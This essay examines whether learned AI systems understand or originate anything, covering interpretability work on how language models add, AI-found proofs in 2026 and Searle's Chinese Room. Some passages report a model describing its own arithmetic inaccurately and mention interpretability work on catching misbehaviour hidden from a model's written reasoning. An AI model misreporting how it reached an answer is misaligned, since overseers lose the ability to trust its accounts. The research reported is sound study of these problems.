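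They could not isolate the exact step that combines the two spirals, and they say Nanda's team couldn't fully isolate the corresponding step either. They also accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use together. Other researchers have argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each carried by particular neurons, rather than a single algorithm. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether such neurons do the same job when a sum appears in symbols, words or computer code.

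*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also found several methods working together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers built a substitute for the model out of 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that people can often label, for example as "ends in 9". They traced how the features affected one another, then checked the result by changing the corresponding activity in the real model.

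Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the total at around 92 by treating the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60. The other handles only the last digits, using a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table to record that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found no sign of it in the model's calculation. They explain that the model learned to add separately from learning to describe addition, which it picked up from text that people wrote. People often can't say how they do something either, as Polanyi's cyclists show. For interpretability, asking a model how it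 works is therefore not a substitute for examining its internal computation.

The mismatch is also good evidence that Claude didn't copy its method from written explanations. Explanations of carrying are common in the text that language models learn from, and Claude can repeat them, but it uses a different procedure that nobody seems to have written down for it.

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. It was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the model had to add 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same feature also helped the model predict the minute at which an observation would end in an astronomical table.

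Researchers have also found some simple reasoning in trained networks. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". Replacing these with features for California made it answer "Sacramento". Anthropic also found that the model used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then translated the result into the right language.

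### How much of this people supplied

A critic can fairly point out that people contributed a great deal. Nanda and colleagues chose a task with one correct answer for every input, and they labelled every training example correctly. They also chose weight decay, without which the network would have kept memorising. People contributed even more to language models, since they wrote the training text. On this reading, gradient descent only found a way to do what the designers had already specified.

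That is accurate, but explicit design requires people to know the "how". If people needed only a task and a way of scoring it, the third premise would be false for every ability they can score. Language models were not even scored directly on the ability in question, addition. During next-word prediction, a wrong total counted against them only as a bad guess at the next word.

The critic has a stronger point about quality, because the procedures recovered from these networks are narrower than the rule of adding columns and carrying, which works for numbers of any length. Nanda's network can't add 113 to anything, because it has no symbol for 113. GPT-J got nearly a fifth of its two-number sums wrong, and all three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested had more trouble with larger numbers. Combining an estimate with a table of last digits works well for 36 + 59, but ten-digit numbers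 would require a very precise estimate. Yudkowsky was right that a compact rule has advantages over a patchwork. A current language model can compensate for its patchwork by writing out the column method step by step, or by writing and running a short program, but its quick internal method may still be unreliable outside the range it learned from.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that the problem is widespread. They compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so it draws only one picture, and the researchers could display each neuron's contribution as a picture too. The first network came from Picbreeder, a project in which people repeatedly picked images they found interesting and a program produced variations on them. Nobody had been aiming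 for a skull. The researchers trained the second network by gradient descent to copy the finished image.

The two networks produced the same output but had very different internal structures. The Picbreeder network built the skull from fairly clean parts, while the trained network had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that information about one thing is split into disconnected pieces, as if a model had one way of adding for physics and another for calculus. "Entangled" means that things that should be separate affect each other, so that changing the hair colour in a portrait might also change the trees behind it. Programmers know both faults from badly written software. When the researchers changed individual connections, the Picbreeder network was much better than the trained network at producing sensible variations on the skull.

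Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same faults, and that these would do most harm at the edges of human knowledge, where there are few examples to learn from. This is a hypothesis, based on evidence from very small networks. The evidence from language models is mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku used its feature for 6 plus 9 in citations and astronomical tables as well as in plain sums, and a fractured model should lack that kind of reuse. But in the Dallas example, a shortcut straight to "Austin" operated alongside the reasoning through Texas, which looks like the redundancy Kumar and colleagues describe. AI systems also solved previously unsolved mathematical problems in 2026, so if large models are badly fractured, this has done less damage at the edges of knowledge than one might have expected.

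Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't support the third premise. Nobody designed the Picbreeder network's internal structure either, and it was the better of the two networks. The comparison suggests that some ways of building without understanding work better than others, and that a training target may be a worse guide than people following their curiosity.

### How much of a current model anyone can explain

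Nobody can explain how any leading language model works as a whole. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Tracing a single short prompt could take a person hours. Their addition result is a simplified sketch of how one model answers one type of question.

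Despite some progress since then, this is still true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, lists three problems that it describes as open but not insurmountable. Researchers who find a mechanism behind a behaviour can't easily tell whether it is the only one. The work gets much harder with larger models and longer answers. And knowing where a behaviour comes from doesn't guarantee that anyone can control it, partly because other parts of a network may take over when researchers disable one.

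Two leading research groups no longer make complete explanation their main aim. Nanda and other members of a Google DeepMind team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would be directly useful for safety. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, which Lindsey (2026) described on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team now puts more effort into finding out why a model misbehaved and catching misbehaviour that doesn't show in what the model writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may reveal less.

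Some newer tools are designed to find out what a model is representing at a given moment, without explaining every step that led to it. One is the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably picks up the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, such as "Texas" in the Dallas question. This is useful for monitoring, but finding "Texas" doesn't explain how the model got there from Dallas.

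The most optimistic recent claim is that researchers have mostly misread the many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who helped develop methods for studying single neurons, argued this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Researchers had concluded that networks pack several concepts into each neuron because they have too few neurons to give each concept its own. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

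Cammarata thinks that neurons often acquire odd-looking combinations of functions by starting with one idea and extending to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its functions were unrelated. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles" and estimated that roughly 90% of these poles have one main function. Only about 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found just 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable by its most generous measure.

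Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job, and other researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Both estimates could be roughly right, because they measure different things. A label such as "responds to the *Titanic*" describes when a neuron is active, but not what the rest of the network does with its output, so researchers could label most of a network's neurons and still not know how it produces its answers. Nanda and colleagues worked out the complete method, apart from some details, that the neurons carry out in a network with one layer and one task, but nobody has done that for a model that can hold a conversation.

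If Cammarata is right, though, that may be possible one day. People would then learn how a machine reasons by studying one they had already built, whereas Deutsch expects them to need the theory before they can build one.

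## Whether learned systems originate anything

Networks that learn to add use procedures nobody wrote, but people could already add. Coming up with a new method would be more impressive, and Lovelace's dictum is that computers can't do that.

By her standard, a system originates a method if the method works and nobody gave it to the system. This is hard to judge for language models because they have learned from an enormous amount of other people's work. People learn from others too, and in 1950 Turing asked how anyone could be certain that his own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. We credit a mathematician with a new proof even though she learned her trade from textbooks. To treat machines the same way, we should ask whether the decisive idea was already in the material the system learned from or came from its user.

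### The Lovelace Test

In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a different standard. They complained that people who built machines for the Turing Test had mostly resorted to tricks, and knew perfectly well that there was no mind behind them. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces something, such as a story, a piece of music or a program.
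2. The result is not a hardware fluke, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it.
3. The machine's designers can't explain how it produced the result, and neither can anyone else with their knowledge and resources.

The third condition excludes tricks, because whoever wrote a trick can explain it. A surprising result is not enough to pass, and Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) warns against confusing surprising results with creativity. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they could explain any of them by the search and scoring rules they had written.

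But this condition tests the designers' understanding, and people who build learned systems often don't understand them. When Nanda and colleagues had just trained their network to add modulo 113, it would have passed by answering 37 for 100 + 50, because nobody could have explained how it got that answer. Once they had worked out that it used trigonometry, it would have failed with the same answer, although its parameters hadn't changed. A chatbot that kept repeating a word for reasons nobody could find would also pass.

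Bringsjord and his colleagues could insist on a looser sense of "explain", in which listing every multiplication that led to an answer is enough. Anthropic's engineers could in principle do that for Claude. By that standard, every digital computer fails the test, whatever it produces, and a composer would fail too if scientists ever traced her brain activity in the same detail. So the test is either too easy for an opaque network or impossible for any computer, and either way the result doesn't depend on whether the work is original.

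Historians of science have a better method. They can often find out whether a physicist took an idea from a colleague by reading letters and notebooks, without knowing how brains work. For an AI system, the equivalent evidence is the published literature and the record of what people told it.

A famous early case is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone where professionals hardly ever played so early, and commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. It had learned first from records of human games, and it estimated the chance that a person would have made that move at about one in 10,000. It chose the move by searching ahead and using what it had learned from playing against itself. AlphaGo was not copying anyone, but people had chosen the game for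 it, and the rules defined exactly what counted as winning.

### New mathematics with little human guidance

In mathematics, as in Go, a computer can check the result, provided the proof is fully formal. AI systems solved many open mathematical problems in 2026, and people contributed much more to some of these results than to others.

In May an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Four points can give five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős thought that for large n the number of pairs could not grow faster than

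n^(1 + C/log log n),

where C is a constant. The exponent creeps down towards 1 as n increases, so this is only slightly faster than n itself. The model found that the number can grow faster, using ideas from algebraic number theory that specialists had not expected to matter for such an elementary question. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as saying that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post, for *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), that the solution came from a general model, not one tuned for mathematics, and that no person contributed to it.

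In the same month, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that AI systems were still mostly rehashing techniques from the literature. Both descriptions may be accurate. The solution to Erdős's problem was new, although the algebraic number theory it used was already in the literature, and people often become known for applying an existing technique where nobody thought it would work.

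A result from October is harder to describe as rehashing. In a 3-SAT problem, each condition has three parts, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and the task is to find a setting of all the variables that makes at least one part of every condition true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, or about 10³⁰ if n is 100. There are better methods than trying them all, but many computer scientists believed the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that any method must take at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. As n grows, the exponent in the algorithm's running time becomes an ever smaller fraction of n.

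The model could not have looked this algorithm up, since the literature it learned from was mostly written on the assumption that no such algorithm existed. People did formulate the hypothesis and make it famous enough to be worth attacking. But if Lovelace's dictum means that a computer can do only what we know how to order it to do, this result is a counterexample, because nobody knew how to solve 3-SAT that fast.

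Someone particularly well qualified to judge has commented on the novelty of OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, such as x − y = 3 modulo 7. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by choosing a value for one unknown and using the equations to work out the rest. The conjecture deals with the case where a few equations may be wrong. It implies that, if the modulus is large enough, even telling whether nearly all the equations can hold together or hardly any can is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

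The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards a proof when OpenAI released one on 6 October, along with hundreds of other results. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes the messages she sent him that day. Proofs in this area usually write a solution in a redundant code so that random spot checks will catch a false one. Moshkovitz wrote that OpenAI's proof uses a completely new code, unlike either of the two standard ones, and called it "alien craziness". She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI's help to read it.

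Moshkovitz had had the paper for only a day, and she might later find that it resembles older work. But she knew what people had already tried, and she had no obvious reason to overpraise a machine that had just solved the main problem of her career.

None of these results founded a new field, though a new code is at least a new tool. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying in August that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics. He said this before the Unique Games proof, but in each of these cases the model answered a question that people had asked.

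### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. If P(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is the standard estimate of that number, the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never very far off. For every x above a few thousand,

|P(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln x / 8π.

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The formula allows an error of about 1.1 million there, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. Computers could confirm such cases individually, but nobody could prove that the pattern never breaks.

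On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof was 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

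Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on who did what. Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a toy problem, and he guided the search to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him.

He gives one of Claude's suggestions as an example. For a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, there is an older method, due to Sergei Stepanov, that limits the number of solutions to an equation. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated ones more than once. If someone can construct a polynomial that has a zero repeated m times at each of N solutions, then

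m × N ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m,

and a large m gives a tight limit. Repeated zeros show up when one differentiates the polynomial, but there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, and considered applying many of them in a chain. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and he says there were tens of such moments.

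Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, objects to the widespread impression that AI produced the proof alone. He points out that the work took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and he doubts that current AI could have managed without it. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory, which he describes as an impressive use of brute force that did not generalise to much else. Two days after the announcement, he wrote that he had not heard of any new techniques in the proof.

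Marcus is right that Alpöge guided Claude, but if two people had divided the work the same way, nobody would deny that the one in Claude's role had originated something. His doubt about whether AI could have done it alone is harder to assess, because Alpöge's help doesn't show what would have happened without it. The 3-SAT result suggests that some problems of similar fame need less help. So does a VentureBeat article that credits some recently solved conjectures in combinatorics to a 16-year-old running an AI system from her laptop.

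The comparison also overlooks that Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, while Claude also repairs software and explains puns.

Alpöge's most important contribution may have been deciding to try. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave an effort like this a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. If Claude had picked problems by its own estimates, it would probably have skipped this one.

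Credit is even less clear for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI announced a solution in September. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, says that people and AI both made crucial contributions. He adds that OpenAI's account of who did what differs substantially from that of Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working on the problem with Alpöge. Everyone agrees that the solution builds on an approach by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. This case is weak evidence of machine originality, and there's no need to rely on it.

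### Where answers are harder to check

Marcus also argues that the Riemann proof depended on resources other subjects lack. Lean can check a proof automatically, and its library, mathlib, contains over two million lines of mathematics that people formalised over several years. Medicine and business have no equivalent of either. This is a good reason not to expect equally original work in every subject, though it doesn't make the ideas in the proof any less original.

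The evidence from physics is mixed. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of problems that the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected from other physicists, who had solved them but never published the answers. Each problem would take a leading physicist about a day. The best models solved about 60% in September, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%. The models can't have memorised the answers. But physicists had found those answers by ordinary means, so a model could get them right without inventing a method.

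In biology it can be hard even to establish that a finding is new. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called this "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In *The New York Times*'s *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic had said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology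 team cannot see them.

If that is right, two groups found the same thing independently, which is common in science and doesn't diminish either group's work. If the Copenhagen work did somehow reach the agents, they may have rediscovered very little. Outsiders can't tell from the published facts which happened, so this finding should count for much less than the 3-SAT algorithm.

The clearest evidence against originality in learned systems comes from everyday research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) describes how six recent models performed on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. All six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better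 work by people.

That preference may largely explain why models do worse outside mathematics. On Deutsch's account, people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. A model working on a proof can guess freely because Lean will reject whatever doesn't work. No such checker rejects a dull idea for a research report, so the model has to do it, and a model that prefers its own weak draft to a better one will do it badly. If this is the reason, present models are much better at having new ideas than at recognising good ones. But they may simply have fewer new ideas outside mathematics, and Epoch's results don't show which explanation is right.

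### Proofs that nobody understands

Some philosophers doubt that the mathematical results are achievements. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and other mathematicians could then follow the argument instead of taking the result on trust. A formal proof can be correct without anyone grasping those ideas. De Toffoli and Duede think the recent flood of such proofs should make mathematicians reconsider what they want from a proof.

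Many mathematicians shared this concern before AI made it urgent. Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that they complain privately about their profession's obsession with being first to prove theorems, when much of the hard work is making sense of existing results.

If De Toffoli and Duede are right about what a proof is, the 17 million lines are not yet a proof, only extremely good evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But whether people can understand an argument depends on the readers as well as the text, and it can change. If number theorists condense this argument into something they can follow, the short version will be a proof by De Toffoli and Duede's definition, but the idea of a chain with √X links will still have come from Claude. So even if they are right about when a theorem counts as proved, that doesn't determine who had the ideas.

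This kind of condensing has already happened elsewhere. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days. When Moshkovitz was struggling with the Unique Games paper, she asked Astra what one of its key components was for, and Astra answered by combining claims from all over the paper. Alpöge expects other people to simplify the Riemann proof massively. If nobody ever understood it, De Toffoli and Duede would have a good case that mathematics had gained little. Even then, the hypothesis would be true, and people would not have known how to prove it.

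### Who decides what matters

Even if machines can supply the proofs, people may still have to decide which theorems are worth proving. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) argues that this decision is now a central part of a mathematician's job. Most true theorems have no practical use, so their importance comes from the value people give them. Mathematicians could once mostly judge a result by whether it solved a notoriously hard problem. Now that machines can solve such problems on demand, Braverman thinks mathematicians should openly change what they reward. He compares them to appraisers who lower the price of gold after someone invents alchemy.

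His reason is that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", however capable it becomes, though he accepts that AI can help to explore and evaluate questions. This seems correct, but it concerns authority rather than intelligence. Chess players can't decide what matters to mathematicians either, and nobody concludes that chess players lack an ingredient of intelligence. A machine could still originate a problem that nobody had thought of, even if mathematicians decided whether it mattered.

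Whether machines can pose new problems is an empirical question about their abilities, and at present they seem to do it rarely. The problems in the best-known results of 2026 all came from people, and many were decades old. This may be partly because people keep giving models old problems, since solving a famous one makes an impressive demonstration. A new problem has no reputation, and no proof checker can confirm that it is interesting.

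### Altman's test

Deutsch regards choosing problems as the main part of human thinking, and the test he accepted includes it. On 24 September 2025 Altman spoke at the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin. According to Telecom Live's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*, his host asked about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by connecting Deutsch by video from Oxford.

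Altman proposed a test in which a future GPT-8 works out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum physics. The model can also tell the story of how it did this, including which problems it had been thinking about and "why it decided to work on that" (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*). Altman asked whether this would convince Deutsch that the model was a general intelligence, and Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes" (SlashGear, *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*).

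A model's account of its own motives needs checking. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding two numbers by carrying the 1, but its internal calculation had worked quite differently. A language model could just as easily produce a moving but false account of how it became interested in gravity. Records of what people asked it to do would be better evidence, because they would show whether anyone had given it the problem.

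Fourteen months later, a paper seemed to bring the test closer. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity in four spacetime dimensions. Chandrasekaran is a physicist at Stanford who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra helped with several of the calculations and proofs over months, using about 400 million tokens, the pieces of words such models process.

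The usual approach treats gravity as small ripples on a fixed spacetime, and the calculations produce infinities that physicists can't remove. Chandrasekaran instead divides spacetime into regions called causal diamonds. A diamond contains everything that light leaving one event could reach on its way to a certain later event. The plan has three main steps:

1. Describe the gravitational field by what happens on the diamond's surface, which consists of two cones of light rays, and solve Einstein's constraints there.
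2. Turn that description into a quantum theory.
3. Glue neighbouring diamonds together to recover a larger spacetime.

Chandrasekaran argues that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states. From this the paper derives the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, A/4Għ, where A is the area of its horizon, G is Newton's constant and ħ is the quantum constant. (The formula leaves out the speed of light by setting it to 1.)

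Other physicists quickly found serious gaps in the paper. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, thinks the classical part looks sound, but that the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He says it assumes, instead of showing, that its theory has a symmetry any such theory must have, and that its route back to Einstein's theory relies on a quantity it never constructs. He had a group of Claude agents list 21 known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against them. By their count, it solves one, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim has not checked every detail of the list, but he knows the subject well enough to be confident of his general verdict.

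Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, examines the claim about finitely many states. Chandrasekaran limits a diamond's size with a kind of clock, which measures how far light has to travel to reach the diamond's widest part. For a single ray, the reading before quantum effects is

ρ × ∫ e^Ξ(v) dv,

where ρ is the radius at the widest part, v measures progress along the ray, and Ξ is the extra focusing caused by gravitational waves. Since Ξ is never negative, waves can only increase the reading. A limit on the reading therefore restricts both the diamond's size and the waves inside it, which is how the paper hopes to end up with a finite number of states.

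Quantum uncertainty undermines this. Mogni shows, in a simplified version of the theory, that when the description includes waves down to a length h, the average focusing must be at least some constant divided by h. As h shrinks, the smallest possible reading exceeds any limit, and no states are left. Physicists often subtract the fluctuations of empty space, but with the kind of clock Mogni considers, doing so lets infinitely many states fit under almost any limit. The argument requires a finite, nonzero number of states. Mogni leaves open whether the full theory could escape the problem, so the comment shows only that the claim is unproved.

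Oppenheim points out that physics has no equivalent of Lean, which lets a computer check a mathematical proof, so a computer can't settle the dispute. Nobody has established that the preprint solves quantum gravity, so the first part of Altman's test is still unmet.

Even if every gap were closed, the last part would also remain unmet. Chandrasekaran is the paper's only author and used the model as an assistant on his own project. Nothing in the accounts of the work suggests that GPT-6 Astra decided to study gravity, so it has no decision to explain. Deutsch had apparently not commented on the preprint by early December, but under the terms he accepted in Berlin, a model has not done the most important part if a person picks the problem and directs the work.

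The test's terms are demanding. The problem of quantum gravity is about a century old, so any physicist who takes it up today has inherited it. A model that solved it because someone asked it to would fail the test, even though it would have originated the theory. Deutsch agreed only that passing the test would be convincing, not that failing it would prove a machine unintelligent.

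## Whether intelligent behaviour could still leave something out

Deutsch agreed that a machine would convince him if it worked out quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem. The American philosopher John Searle, by contrast, argued that a computer could give all the answers an intelligent person gives and still understand nothing, because running a program is never enough for understanding.

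### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was responding to programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets one burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A program with some stored facts about restaurants could work out that he didn't eat it, though the story doesn't mention this. Some researchers concluded that such programs understood the stories. Searle tested this by imagining himself doing the program's job:

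1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English.
2. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. The rulebook tells him which symbols to pass back, and he recognises them only by their shapes.
3. Although he doesn't know it, the people are sending him stories and questions, and he is sending them answers.
4. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's.
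5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
6. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

Searle grants the machine perfect behaviour in the fourth step, so his conclusion is about minds and sets no limit on what computers can do. The origin of the rulebook doesn't matter to his argument either. If training had produced rules that nobody understood, he could still follow them without knowing any Chinese. Learned systems are therefore a good answer to Larson and to much of what Deutsch says, but not to Searle.

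Searle later put the argument more formally. *Searle*, lecture notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, gives a version in which programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone isn't enough for content. The argument for the last step is that one system of symbols can have endless interpretations. The same marks, shuffled by the same rules, could record a chess game or a battle, and nothing in the marks determines which.

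Searle thought that some machines could have minds. He called the brain a machine, and wrote in *Minds, brains, and programs* that "only a machine could think". In his view, brains produce understanding through their causal powers, much as certain glands produce milk, and a computer simulation of those glands produces no milk. An artificial device could understand if it had the same powers, even if it was not made of neurons. But Searle never identified these powers, so nobody can check whether a given computer has them.

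### The systems and robot replies

According to the systems reply, Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook and symbols does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This doesn't quite follow, because something can go on in a person without the person knowing about it. If he memorised a rulebook for adding with numerals he had never seen, he could produce correct sums without knowing that he was adding. Searle could say that this counts as adding only because somebody else interprets the symbols as numbers, whereas a Chinese speaker understands Chinese whatever anyone else thinks. So the reply works only if understanding is more like adding than like feeling a pain.

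The picture of a man with a rulebook also makes the task look far smaller than it is. If a language model uses 100 billion parameters for every word, a man doing one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years to produce one word. Our intuition about what such a process could amount to is therefore unreliable, even if Searle was right that speed makes no difference to whether something understands.

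Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world, such as hamburgers, as well as to other symbols. Searle said they were conceding that shuffling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and learns no Chinese.

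Again, Searle is looking for understanding in the man when the claim is about the robot. The reply also weakens his formal argument. If a symbol appears whenever a hamburger is in front of the camera, and makes the robot reach for it, that symbol can't just as easily stand for a chess move. This connection to the world may give the symbol meaning without giving the robot experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that people who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness can hold that a program creates the first without the second.

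### Consciousness and being alive

Searle left open which features of the brain matter. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) suggests an answer for consciousness, though not for understanding in general. He argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive.

Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, and consciousness by whether it feels like something to be that system. An ant that learns its way home across a desert shows some intelligence, whether or not it feels anything. He thinks people confuse intelligence with consciousness because both seem distinctively human, and that fluent language makes the mistake especially tempting.

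He mainly disputes the assumption that the right computation would be enough for consciousness. In a digital computation only the order of the steps matters, so an engineer could pause a computer for an hour between two steps and get the same answer. Nobody could do that to a brain. Brains also have continuous electric fields and chemicals that drift between cells. A computer can approximate these, perhaps well enough to reproduce behaviour, but the approximation wouldn't be enough for consciousness if consciousness depends on the processes themselves.

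Seth's positive case starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by constantly guessing what is causing its sensory signals. Some of these signals come from inside the body, and the brain uses its guesses about them to keep the body alive. Seth suspects that this regulation underlies conscious experience and extends down to the metabolism of single cells. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an introduction to an interview with Seth, gives the example of neurons that interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include its metabolism too.

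That title is stronger than Seth's conclusion. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. He also doesn't insist that life must be carbon-based.

Even sympathetic commentators on Seth's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* disagreed with him about why life matters. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith welcomes the biological approach but, in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), calls Seth's ambitious use of predictive processing "probably a wrong turn". Prediction does look like an odd foundation for the view, given that language models learn by predicting. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks the approach is indispensable but notes that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If so, engineers might be able to build a nonliving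 machine that has them.

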